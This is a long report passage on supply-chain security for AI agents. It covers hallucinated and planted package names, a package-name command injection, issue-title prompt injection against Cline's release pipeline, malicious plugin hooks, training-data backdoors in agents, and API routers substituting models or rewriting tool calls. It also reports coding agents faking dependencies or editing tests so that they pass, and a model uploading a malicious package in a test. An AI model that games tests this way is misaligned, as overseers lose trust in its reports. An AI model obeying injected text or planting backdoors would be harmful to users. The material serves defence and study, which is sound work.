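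Package names invented by AI models can spread without an attacker. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered react-codeshift, which a model had apparently made by combining the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Xygeni reports that instruction files written by AI for other agents had already spread the name to 237 code repositories. In an earlier experiment, a researcher registered a harmless package under the invented name huggingface-cli. It received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba copied the install command into the instructions for one of its projects.

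Attackers can also plant a package name instead of waiting for a model to invent one. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) shows that a malicious "skill" (a file of instructions that extends what an agent can do) can steer the agent towards a dependency the attacker chose.

Agents are even less careful about a package's source. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that coding agents installed packages from untrusted registries and hidden package lists almost without exception. An attacker who can edit a project's setup guide may not need a convincing package name. The firm can prevent this by configuring its network to let installers reach only its approved registries.

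The version matters too. In the tests in *YUL* (2026), agents listed an outdated dependency in 29% of runs with Claude Opus and 39% with DeepSeek. *YUL* checks the agent's dependency file before any install command runs. Always taking the newest version isn't safe either, because nobody has had time to find malware in it. A reasonable compromise is to require versions that are at least a few days old and have no known serious flaw, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

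### A package name that ran commands

A package name can be dangerous even if no such package exists. An Amazon Web Services (AWS) toolkit for building agents has a function, install_packages(), that adds Python packages to a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Sergio Garcia, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, found that the function inserted each name into a command after an inadequate check.

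AWS's notice of the first flaw, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), explains that a crafted package name could add options to the command. One option made the installer fetch packages from a server the attacker chose, and another could expose files in the sandbox. Smith's *A Package Name Was All It Took* (2026) adds that the check blocked five special characters but not the line break. If an attacker supplied "pandas", a line break and a command, the sandbox installed pandas and then ran the attacker's command.

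AWS replaced the list of forbidden characters with a pattern for valid names. The pattern accepted almost anything inside square brackets, which Python developers use to request optional extras. Garcia put a command there, and it ran. In July, AWS released a version that also puts each name in quotation marks, so the system reads it as text. Developers adopted essentially the same fix for customers' input to databases, and it is more reliable than trying to list every dangerous character.

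The commands stayed inside the sandbox, as intended. But some customers had given the sandbox a role in their cloud account, which let the commands obtain the role's temporary credentials and use all its permissions. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), the notice of the second flaw, tells customers who can't upgrade not to pass "untrusted or model-generated input" to the function. The June notice recommended writing a fixed list of approved names into the application. Both precautions still make sense after the upgrade, because correct quoting doesn't stop an agent from installing a malicious package under its proper name.

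### Agents in build and review pipelines

Once the agent has chosen a package, it has to make the program work, and it may cheat to do so. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) gave agents projects that needed a package they couldn't download without credentials. The agents could make the tests pass only by writing a substitute for the package or changing the tests. SetupX, a setup agent, has reported success in such cases. The wholesaler's agent might write a fake barcode reader that always returns the number the test expects. Running the original tests on a clean machine with the real package would expose this.

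Reviewing agents are exposed to text from outsiders. Cline, an open-source coding tool, had an agent that sorted new issues on GitHub, where anybody can report one. In February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan described how an attacker could take over Cline's releases using only an issue title. The title became part of the agent's prompt, and instructions in it could make the agent run the attacker's code. That code could fill a cache that the nightly release job also used, and steal the publishing credentials when the job ran. Eight days later, someone used a stolen credential to publish a version of Cline that installed an unrelated agent on users' computers. That version stayed available for about eight hours.

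The issue-sorting agent had no publishing credentials, but it shared a cache with a job that did. The TanStack attackers used the same weakness in May. A list of what an agent can do must therefore include every place where it can write files that a more privileged program might use.

An attacker can exploit the same kind of pipeline without an agent. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes a project whose release job started whenever any user commented "npm publish" on a proposed change. The job fetched the proposed code and ran the installer on it. If the project replaced this trigger with an agent that judges whether a comment is a genuine release request, attackers could try to persuade the agent too. npm now refuses publishing tokens from jobs started by a comment.

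The agent's own software is part of the supply chain too. Many agents accept plugins, which can include hooks, commands that the agent's software runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. In *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published harmless plugins and then added malicious hooks in an update. Across 1,000 runs on seven agent programs, the attack fully succeeded 77% of the time. The model's resistance to manipulation made no difference, because the software ran the commands without going through the model. Three scanners together missed 47.5% of the malicious plugins. These figures assume that the user has installed the plugin and received the update, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed in practice. A firm can protect itself by locking plugin versions and having someone approve any new hook.

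### Publishing under an abandoned name

npm introduced trusted publishing in July 2025 so that maintainers would no longer need to store long-lived publishing credentials. Instead, the maintainer registers one GitHub repository and one workflow file with npm as the package's permitted source. Each run of the workflow receives a signed token from GitHub that identifies it, and npm accepts this token in return for a publishing credential that lasts only minutes. GitHub (2025) promised that every package published this way would carry cryptographic proof of its source and build environment.

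The weakness was in how npm recognised the repository (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). GitHub's tokens contain both a repository's name and its permanent number, but npm checked only the name until the repository had published its first release. If the maintainer set up trusted publishing and then renamed or deleted the repository before that first release, anybody could claim the old name, add a workflow file with the expected filename and publish new versions of the package.

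Researchers at Bloom Security found more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month, and demonstrated the attack on a package of their own. A malicious release would also have carried valid provenance naming the attacker's repository, and that name would have matched the one npm had on file. As with the customer-service agents that looked up accounts by an email address in the message, the software relied on a name that someone else could use, even though a permanent identifier was available.

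Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, 2026, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on October 2. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that a new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless it has been used to publish successfully, and that the first release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

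The flaw matters more when agents install packages, because they install many. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports Bloom's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting their dependencies. Twenty developers would account for about 7,000 installs a month, too many for staff to examine one by one. Bloom's customers pay it to block such installs, and its figures come from dozens of organisations that may not be typical.

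Fixing the name check doesn't help when an attacker controls the real repository. On June 1, 2026, attackers released more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a worm that steals credentials. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that they used a maintainer's account to add a counterfeit release workflow to short-lived branches, which are parallel copies of the code. They didn't touch the main branch, which Red Hat had protected. npm accepted the releases, and the packages carried valid provenance. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another compromised package with valid provenance in September.

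### Agents as outside contributors

Open-source projects have long accepted code from strangers. A stranger proposes a change from a separate copy, automated tests run without access to secrets, and a maintainer decides whether to accept the change. The same procedure suits coding agents, including those a firm runs itself, because an outsider may have influenced what the agent wrote, and sometimes the model misbehaves on its own. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a test.

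npm now supports part of this arrangement. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduces a token with which an automated job can submit a new version but not release it. A maintainer has to approve the release with a second factor, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) adds that approval is possible only after a malware scan. The token is still powerful, because it can change the labels that determine which existing version users receive by default. An agent with this token couldn't publish new malware directly, but it could direct users back to an old version with a known flaw.

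People may approve releases as carelessly as they approve other requests from agents. But projects publish far less often than agents run commands, so maintainers have more time for each decision. A useful approval screen would list new dependencies, new install scripts and any files in the package that don't appear in the source code.

Another change limits what a malicious package can do during installation. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced that npm would stop running packages' install scripts unless the project explicitly allows them. The project keeps its list of permitted scripts in an ordinary file, so the firm must stop the agent from editing that file without review. This setting doesn't prevent a malicious package from running harmful code later, when the program first uses it.

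### What signatures and bills of materials prove

The TanStack and Red Hat packages both had valid provenance, so a buyer needs to know what a provenance record guarantees. SLSA defines levels of guarantee. At Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and authenticates the record of how it did so. npm's built-in provenance meets this level. It stops an impostor who registers a similar package but can't produce a record that names the genuine repository. At Level 3, the service must also keep builds from interfering with one another and from accessing the signing identity, which TanStack's build platform did not do.

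Level 3 still requires trust, but in a different party. On GitHub, a project currently reaches that level by using a shared workflow, so the package's users rely on whoever controls the workflow. Neither level covers malicious code that was already in the source. SLSA's separate Source Track records whether a change went through the required review and which identities took part, and a buyer can require that record too.

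Two further checks can detect an attack from outside the build. The first is an alert whenever a failed run publishes a release. Both of the TanStack runs that published malware ended with the status "failure", and SLSA estimates that such an alert would have caught the attack within minutes. The second is for an independent organisation to rebuild the package from its source on separate machines. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives the same file, any difference from the published version reveals tampering during the build.

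Model files need similar checks. A model consists largely of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and code that uses them. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Google's guidance by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), describes several malicious models from 2023 and early 2024 that contained ordinary malware, which could steal data from people who downloaded them or run an attacker's commands. Some file formats allow this because loading them can run code. A format that stores only numbers removes that danger, and scanners can look for malicious code in other formats.

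To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes and signs the list. A user who downloads the model recomputes the hashes to check whether any file has changed since it was signed. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, offered signing by 2024, but Chaudhuri and colleagues found that developers seldom used it, probably because managing the keys was too much work.

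A software bill of materials lists a program's components so that a firm can quickly find every product that uses a faulty one. For a model, the list should also include the datasets, base model and training software. Chaudhuri and colleagues stress that datasets are a new class of dependency. But a bill of materials is only the publisher's statement, and signing it doesn't make it complete.

| Record | What it establishes | What can still get through |
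|---|---|---|
| Package signature | The key's holder signed these exact files | Malware signed with a stolen identity |
| SLSA Build Level 2 | Which hosted service built the package, and from which repository | An outsider's code inside the build |
| SLSA Build Level 3 | The same, and that other builds could not interfere | Malicious code in the source |
| Model signature | Nobody has changed the weights since the publisher signed them | A backdoor from training |
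| AI bill of materials | What the publisher says went into the model | A poisoned or unlisted dataset |

### Backdoors in correctly signed weights

A backdoor in a model is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. If o is the input and t the trigger, the model behaves as follows:

if o contains t: the attacker's action
otherwise: normal behaviour.

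A scanner can search for ordinary malware because it is code, but a model's backdoor is spread across the same billions of numbers that produce its normal answers. A valid signature shows only that the model hasn't changed since the publisher signed it, so a backdoor inserted before then passes the check. Provenance can accurately record which company trained the model and on what dataset, and the bill of materials can list that dataset, without anyone knowing that an attacker wrote part of the data. Testing doesn't help much either, because the testers don't know which input triggers the backdoor.

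In 2025, Souly and colleagues, from organisations including Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the attack depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. People had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain share, which would make large models hard to poison. If that were true, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed more than 5,000 for the largest.

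The backdoor in that experiment did no more than make the model write gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. More complicated behaviour may require more documents, and today's leading models are much larger than those tested. Still, the result undermines the idea that a huge dataset dilutes an attack, and anyone can put 250 pages on the web.

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted a more dangerous backdoor in agents, whose trigger made the agent send private user information to the attacker's server. They fine-tuned (further trained) small open models on records of agents completing tasks. They tested three routes into the supply chain on two benchmarks, one for customer-service agents that use tools and one for agents that browse the web.

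| What the attacker controls | Poisoned examples | Data leaks, tool use | Data leaks, web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some of the training records | 100 for tool use, 454 for browsing | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| The base model, which the developer then trains on clean data | None in the clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| A tool or web page that an agent visits while recording examples | 200 for tool use, 1,242 for browsing | 100% | 91.7% |

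The poisoned examples made up 1% to 5% of the training records in the first and third routes. In the tool-use tests, 40 examples had no effect, 80 caused leaks in about 1% of tasks, and 100 caused leaks in 97%.

The third route is the most worrying because the attacker never touches the training data. Developers often have a strong model perform thousands of tasks and train a cheaper model on the recordings. If a web page visited during a task contains a prompt injection and the strong model follows it, the cheaper model learns from the recording to do the same. To check whether this was just ordinary prompt injection, Boisvert and colleagues tested the same injected text on the cheaper models before training. It worked 17% of the time in the tool-use tests and 41% in the browsing tests, well below the rates after training.

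A developer watching the agent's performance would see nothing wrong. In the tool-use tests, training on the poisoned recordings raised the share of tasks completed from 22.6% to 43.8%. Further training that rewarded the agent only for completing tasks raised that share again and left the backdoor intact, because leaking the data did not stop the agent from finishing its task.

Four models that screen training data also failed. The best result was on the web recordings, where one model found 69.3% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms but missed more than 300. In the first route, a backdoor had begun to appear at 225. A method that examines the weights detected every triggered task, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tool-use tasks and all the harmless browsing tasks. It might work better with more suitable reference data, but a firm that downloads a stranger's model usually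 won't have that data.

All these agents used models that are now old and have at most 32 billion parameters, and the attacker knew which actions the agents could take. Within that range, larger models were no safer. The backdoor worked 47% of the time at 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time at 7, 14 and 32 billion. In the browsing tests, a trigger made of random characters worked only 8.4% of the time, while a natural-sounding one worked 98.2% of the time. This gives defenders a modest advantage, because attackers have some reason to choose phrases that can turn up in ordinary text.

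A firm that can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the damage it could do. If an enforcement point lets the wholesaler's agent send data only to known suppliers, the trigger can't make the agent send customer records to a stranger's server. Signatures and bills of materials become useful again once a poisoned dataset is discovered, because they let the firm find every model trained on that dataset and confirm which files the firm is running.

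### Proofs that software can check

For some tasks, a firm can use a model's output without trusting the model. For example, if a model generates a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, a proof checker can mechanically test every step against fixed rules, even if the proof was very hard to find. The checker would reject a false proof from a backdoored model. If the model only classifies a package as safe, the firm has to trust the model.

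In October 2026, Anthropic described a large project of this kind in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Anthropic and its partner Theorem had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the property false. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so long to write. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years.

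Trust moves from the model to the proof checker and the specification, which states precisely what the proof establishes. A checker can be a fairly small program that many people have examined, so the specification needs more attention. For example, a model might prove that the wholesaler's barcode reader can't crash with a memory error on any photograph up to a set size. That would be a stronger guarantee than any number of successful tests, but it wouldn't cover larger photographs. It also wouldn't stop the barcode reader from sending photographs to a stranger, which a program can do without a memory error.

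If the model writes both the specification and the proof, it could prove something true but useless, so a person has to read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof. The firm also has to know that the code it runs is the code the proof describes, which it can check using build provenance and hashes.

Nobody can write a mathematical specification for many everyday questions, such as whether a proposed change is what a customer wanted or whether a package's new maintainer is honest. But parts of a task often have a simple check. The last digit of a standard product barcode depends on all the others, so a few lines of code can catch any single misread digit, whichever model or package read the photograph. The wholesaler can then look up the product in the original order, which catches a valid barcode on the wrong goods.

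## Checking which model an external API is serving

A proof checker works no matter which model wrote the proof, but most of the wholesaler's other evidence applies only to the model it tested. If a firm tests how well a flagship model resists injected instructions and then unknowingly receives a cheaper model, it has probably lost much of that protection.

An API customer names a model in each request, and the reply usually includes a model name along with the text. The endpoint (the address that answers the requests) supplies that name and can put anything there. Nothing in the reply is direct evidence of which weights produced the text. Model substitution means serving a different model from the one the customer named, on some or all requests. The motive is the difference in price between models. In September 2026, OpenAI charged 20 times as much for GPT-6 Sol output as for GPT-6 Luna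 output, according to a price list in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A router that bills for Sol and serves Luna keeps nearly all of the difference.

### Why honest servers also vary

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely fragments. The same question can therefore get different answers from the same weights.

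Switching off the randomness doesn't fully solve this. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different total. If two fragments had almost equal scores, this difference may change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer builds on that fragment.

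Providers also make deliberate changes. Many compress a model by storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, and some add their own system prompt (standing instructions placed before the customer's text) or change the sampling settings. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of the 75 endpoints it scanned on OpenRouter, a large router, reported input lengths that didn't fit the model's official template, sometimes because of a hidden system prompt. An audit method called IRIS flagged differences in 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) attributes those differences to compression and low-level software.

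A difference from the official API does not prove substitution, and it isn't clear what should count as substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes 4-bit versions among the legitimate ways to serve a model, while *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) accepts official 8-bit versions but treats 4-bit ones as substitutes. A buyer can settle the question by naming the precision in the contract.

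### The audit as a hypothesis test

An auditor sends questions to the suspect endpoint and compares the answers with those of a trusted reference. The null hypothesis is that the two behave alike. If P(y | x) is the probability of answer y to question x, then

H₀: P_suspect(y | x) = P_reference(y | x) for every audit question x.

The false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging an endpoint that serves the advertised model, and power is the probability of flagging one that serves a different one. For a given test and number of requests, requiring stronger evidence before flagging lowers both. An endpoint that passes may be serving the advertised model, or the test may have had too little power to detect a substitution.

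This null hypothesis allows only one honest configuration. If the provider has added a harmless system prompt, H₀ is false, and a large enough audit will reject it. When Lu and colleagues compared honest services with the default configuration alone, the average false-alarm rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as the audit grew to four times its original size. The auditor can't solve this by tolerating small differences, because three permitted configurations of Qwen3.5-27B, including one with its reasoning switched off, behaved less like the default than three altered versions of the weights did.

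The better null hypothesis is the composite one that at least one legitimate configuration of the named model explains the answers. The auditor then flags an endpoint only if no such configuration does.

### What the audits compare

**Answer frequencies.** Asked to pick a number at random, models have favourites, and the favourites differ between models. Miao and colleagues put five simple choices of this kind to an endpoint 50 times each and compare the counts with 1,000 reference answers per question, using the chi-squared statistic:

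χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 reference answers were 7, compared with 20 of 50 from the router. Pooling the two gives an expected count of 29.5 for the router and a χ² of about 7.9. An endpoint serving the reference model would differ this much only about five times in a thousand. The method then combines the results from all five questions so that one strong difference can count even if the other four show none. It separated nearly all of the 240 pairings of 16 models, and each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models priced. But it has a single reference configuration, so changed settings could trigger a flag even when the model was the right one.

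**Text scored under the claimed model.** If the weights are public, the auditor can run them and calculate how surprising each returned answer is. Mei and colleagues score an answer as

z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprise at fragment t (minus the logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprise the model expects at that point and σₜ² is the variance. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method first finds the temperature that centres them on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. The threshold for that count comes from the auditor's own runs in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

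Mei and colleagues collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it and appeared honest from their documentation and a short test. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on each of these endpoints. When simulated services replaced 10% of answers, the method detected the substitution with a probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Substitutes from Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, were hard to detect. In longer answers, the method almost never detected one version of it, even when that version supplied a quarter of the answers. The method also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

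**Crafted questions.** An auditor can also ask questions that the named model answers correctly and cheaper models usually get wrong. *KBF* (2026) builds fingerprints from questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea and measured how often it detected substitution in mixtures of real answers from different models. The audit always detected Claude Haiku 4.5 when it replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers. It detected GPT-6 Luna only 4% of the time at a quarter of the answers and 77.7% of the time at half. Closely related models are harder to tell apart this way because they know similar things, and they are also the substitutes a customer is least likely to notice.

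Some agent services return only tool calls, which leaves little text to analyse. Wang and colleagues therefore compare models by the tools they choose. They offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars with different names, and record its choice 50 times in each of 20 situations. They then add up the squared differences between how often the suspect model and the reference model pick each tool. The test told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open models and never flagged a model compared with itself. When only the system prompt changed, it raised one false alarm in 15 tests, compared with ten for Model Equality Testing, an older method that compares whole answers. Those 15 tests used five small models, so the false-alarm rate for large models is uncertain.

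Lu and colleagues combine several kinds of evidence in CertClaim, which audits coding agents. They list six to nine permitted configurations of the claimed model and run coding tasks in each. They then give the suspect service similar tasks and calculate, for each configuration g, a combined p-value p_g, which is small when that configuration explains the evidence badly. The audit flags the service only if every configuration fails:

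max p_g ≤ 0.05.

The evidence includes how the agent works through a task, how much text it uses, and how it answers separate test questions. All of it has to fit a single configuration, so a substitute can't pass by matching one configuration's workflow and another's answers.

In tests with eight claimed models and about 37,000 agent runs, CertClaim's false-alarm rate was statistically consistent with the 5% limit in all 18 settings. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it detected 97% of substitutes on average. It was weakest at detecting blends of a model's weights with those of its predecessor. None of six earlier methods stayed within the limit in more than 12 settings. AgentProv exceeded it in all 18, and flagged 20% of honest services even in the default configuration. These results are much worse than Wang and colleagues' own, perhaps because Lu and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description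 and tested it on different services. A buyer should measure a method's false-alarm rate on an endpoint known to be honest before accusing a provider of substitution.

| Method | Trusted reference | Size of one audit |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues: answer frequencies | Official API or own copy of the model | 250 requests |
| Mei and colleagues: scored text | Open weights only | 200 requests |
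| Wu and colleagues: crafted questions | Official API | 135 requests |
| Wang and colleagues: tool choices | Official API or open weights | 1,000 requests |
| Lu and colleagues: combined evidence | Official API or open weights; some tests need the weights | Six agent runs plus test questions |

### How common substitution is

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what it calls shadow APIs, services that resell model access in restricted regions without documenting its source. It identifies 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and reports tests of eight models on each of three popular services. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint check. Two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

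False alarms can't easily explain 11 failures in 24 checks. Zhang and colleagues measured a 3% false-alarm rate on endpoints whose model they knew, and that rate would produce about one failure. Lu and colleagues measured 14.6% with the same fingerprinting tool on coding services in their default configuration, but even that would produce only three or four. Still, a fingerprint match supports but doesn't prove a claim about which model ran.

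Passing a fingerprint check doesn't guarantee quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three resellers' services, but its accuracy there on a medical benchmark was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the right model but cut back its reasoning to save money.

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial routers. Its classifier identified 97% of official GPT-5 responses as GPT-5. Across the nine routers that offered the model, the share of responses classified as GPT-5 ranged from 13% to 97%.

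Wu and colleagues tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They flagged seven of the ten that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that didn't. With so few services, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy. When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of router and model had gained or lost a flag. Either the services had changed or the test was unstable, and it's impossible to tell which without a matching retest of the official API.

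Better-documented channels may be safer. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the official versions, and all nine matched. None of these samples was random, so they don't show how common mismatches are across the market, but they are a good reason to be suspicious of a reseller that won't say where its access comes from.

### What 200 requests tell a buyer

Suppose the wholesaler buys Qwen3.8-27B through a router, and that one in five comparable routers replaces 10% of answers with the previous release. The wholesaler runs Mei and colleagues' audit with 200 ordinary requests. They measured a power of 0.69 for that substitute from an outside provider. The threshold is meant to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, so the example assumes 5%.

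| | Substituting | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 138 | 40 | 178 |
| Passed | 62 | 760 | 822 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A flag raises the probability of substitution from 20% to about 78% (138 of 178), and a pass lowers it to about 8% (62 of 822). A flag is a good reason to investigate a router but not to sue, since more than a fifth of flagged routers are serving the model they claim to. Repeating the audit would help identify false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by an unusual system prompt, which would affect the repeat audit too.

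A router that substitutes less often is much harder to catch. At a 10% substitution rate, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute. At 1%, about two do, and there is a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that none does. In this setting the audit flags a router only when at least six answers look atypical. Even if every substituted answer looked atypical and no genuine one did, a router that replaced 1% of answers would be flagged less than 2% of the time. Larger audits help up to a point, and doubling the requests to 400 raised the chance of detecting 10% substitution from 0.69 to 0.93. Substituting rarely also saves the router less money, but it could reserve the cheap model for long, expensive requests.

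The tool-choice test has a similar limit. It failed to detect the substitution of GPT-4o mini for GPT-4o once GPT-4o itself handled half of the requests.

A provider that recognises audits can send them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Lu and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on ten leaked audits. It recognised at least 99.6% of further audits built from artificial coding tasks, but at most 1.1% of those built from real issues in the same software projects as the other users' requests. A provider can also copy the answers to known questions. In one test by Wang and colleagues, a small model trained to imitate a larger one's tool choices passed on the situations it had trained on but failed on new ones. The wholesaler should therefore build its audit from invoices like the ones it normally sends, keep the questions private and spread them over several weeks.

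### Evidence that needs the provider's help

A provider can use a watermark to give buyers some evidence of which model it is serving. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a trusted auditor gives each model a secret preference for certain words, which appears in the summary of the model's reasoning. The auditor can later check a summary for this preference without access to the provider's servers. However, if a separate system writes the summary, the check is not evidence of which model wrote the answer.

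Hardware attestation goes further. The details vary between chips, but a sound version works roughly like this:

1. In the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a private key and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads and keeps that software's memory closed to the machine's owner. The software then hashes the file of weights.
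3. The buyer sends a random number. The chip signs a report that contains the number, both hashes, the version of the chip's own internal software and a fresh encryption key.
4. The buyer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hashes against published values. The random number shows that the report isn't an old one.
5. The buyer encrypts the request with the key in the report, so that only the attested software can read it.

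The report is a claim that a genuine chip of a certain type loaded software with a certain hash, and that this software holds a certain key. The software itself supplies the hash of the weights, so the buyer can trust that hash only after somebody has read the code and confirmed that it hashes the file it runs. If the report covers only the software, the provider can load any weights. Even a complete report is not evidence that the model is safe or that its answers are correct.

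The buyer still has to trust the manufacturer to design the chip properly and guard its keys. The buyer also has to trust the people who reviewed the software and whoever published the expected hashes. The chip must resist physical tampering, because the company under suspicion keeps the machine in its own building. A router between the buyer and that machine needs separate protection.

In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip, Zhu, Yin and colleagues found that its protected mode slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%.

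Recomputation relies on an auditor instead of a chip. The provider records each request, its settings, the random numbers used and the answer, and publishes a hash of the record so that it can't change the record later without detection. An auditor who has the model's weights reruns a random sample of the requests with the same settings and random numbers. If the provider served the genuine model, the rerun should produce the same tokens, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding.

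If the provider replaces 1% of answers, and the auditor checks 300 and recognises every substitute, the chance of catching at least one is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). An outside audit is far less likely to detect such rare substitution. The provider also can't treat audited requests differently, because the auditor chooses them after the provider has answered. The computation required depends on how many answers the auditor checks. Scoring a finished answer takes less computation than writing one, since the model can process all the tokens together. Mei and colleagues needed two to eight minutes on one GPU to score 200 answers in a similar way.

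A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need for an auditor who has the weights. The provider publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produce that output from the given request. Anyone can check the proof, and under standard cryptographic assumptions the provider can't construct a valid one for a different model. Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Newer systems may be faster, but proving would have to be enormously faster than that to be practical for an agent that makes hundreds of model calls in an afternoon.

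| Evidence | What the buyer must still trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical audit | The reference, and that the provider didn't recognise the audit | Usually well under a dollar per audit |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's maker, the software's reviewers and the chip's physical security | Under 7% slower for most queries (2024) |
| Recomputation | The auditor, and that the provider recorded every answer | Scoring a sample of the answers |
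| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the proof software | Up to 15 minutes per run of a mid-sized model (2024) |

Attestation and proofs tie an answer to a particular file of weights, but the buyer still has to match that file to a model name. Anyone can do this for an open model by downloading the official release and computing its hash. For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, only the developer can say which hash belongs to the name, so the wholesaler would have to take OpenAI's word, but no longer the router's.

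## Protecting model responses on their way to the agent

Even if the provider runs exactly the model the wholesaler named, and the model writes a correct payment request, a router can still replace the account number before the request reaches the agent. Evidence about the weights can't reveal this, because the change happens after the model has finished.

### Where the encryption ends

Firms use routers because a single account and key give them access to many models. A router can also switch providers during an outage, find a lower price, or reach models that a provider doesn't sell in the customer's country. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers. LiteLLM, a router that firms can run themselves, has been downloaded over 240 million times from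 Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged programs. By an estimate in *KeyPooling* (2026), OpenRouter handled about 2% of the world's language-model traffic in May 2026.

The agent opens an encrypted connection to the router because the customer entered the router's address. The router decrypts the request, reads it and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. The reply returns the same way. Encryption protects both connections from eavesdroppers, but the router has the whole exchange in plain text.

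Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, write a reply as

r = (x, c),

where x is the text a person reads and c is the part that software executes, such as a tool call. The customer meant to let the router read c in order to forward it, but a router that can read c can also send a different c′. If c′ has the right format, the agent executes it.

The customer also chooses only the first router. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives an example in which a developer buys access from a reseller, the reseller buys it from an aggregator, and the aggregator uses OpenRouter to reach the company that runs the model. Every party on that route can read and change the messages, but the developer knows only the reseller.

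### What 428 routers did

In April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues published the first systematic study of such tampering, *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, executed every tool call it returned, and looked for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. They also sent planted Amazon cloud credentials and a planted cryptocurrency wallet key through the routers, and watched for anyone using them.

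| What happened | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
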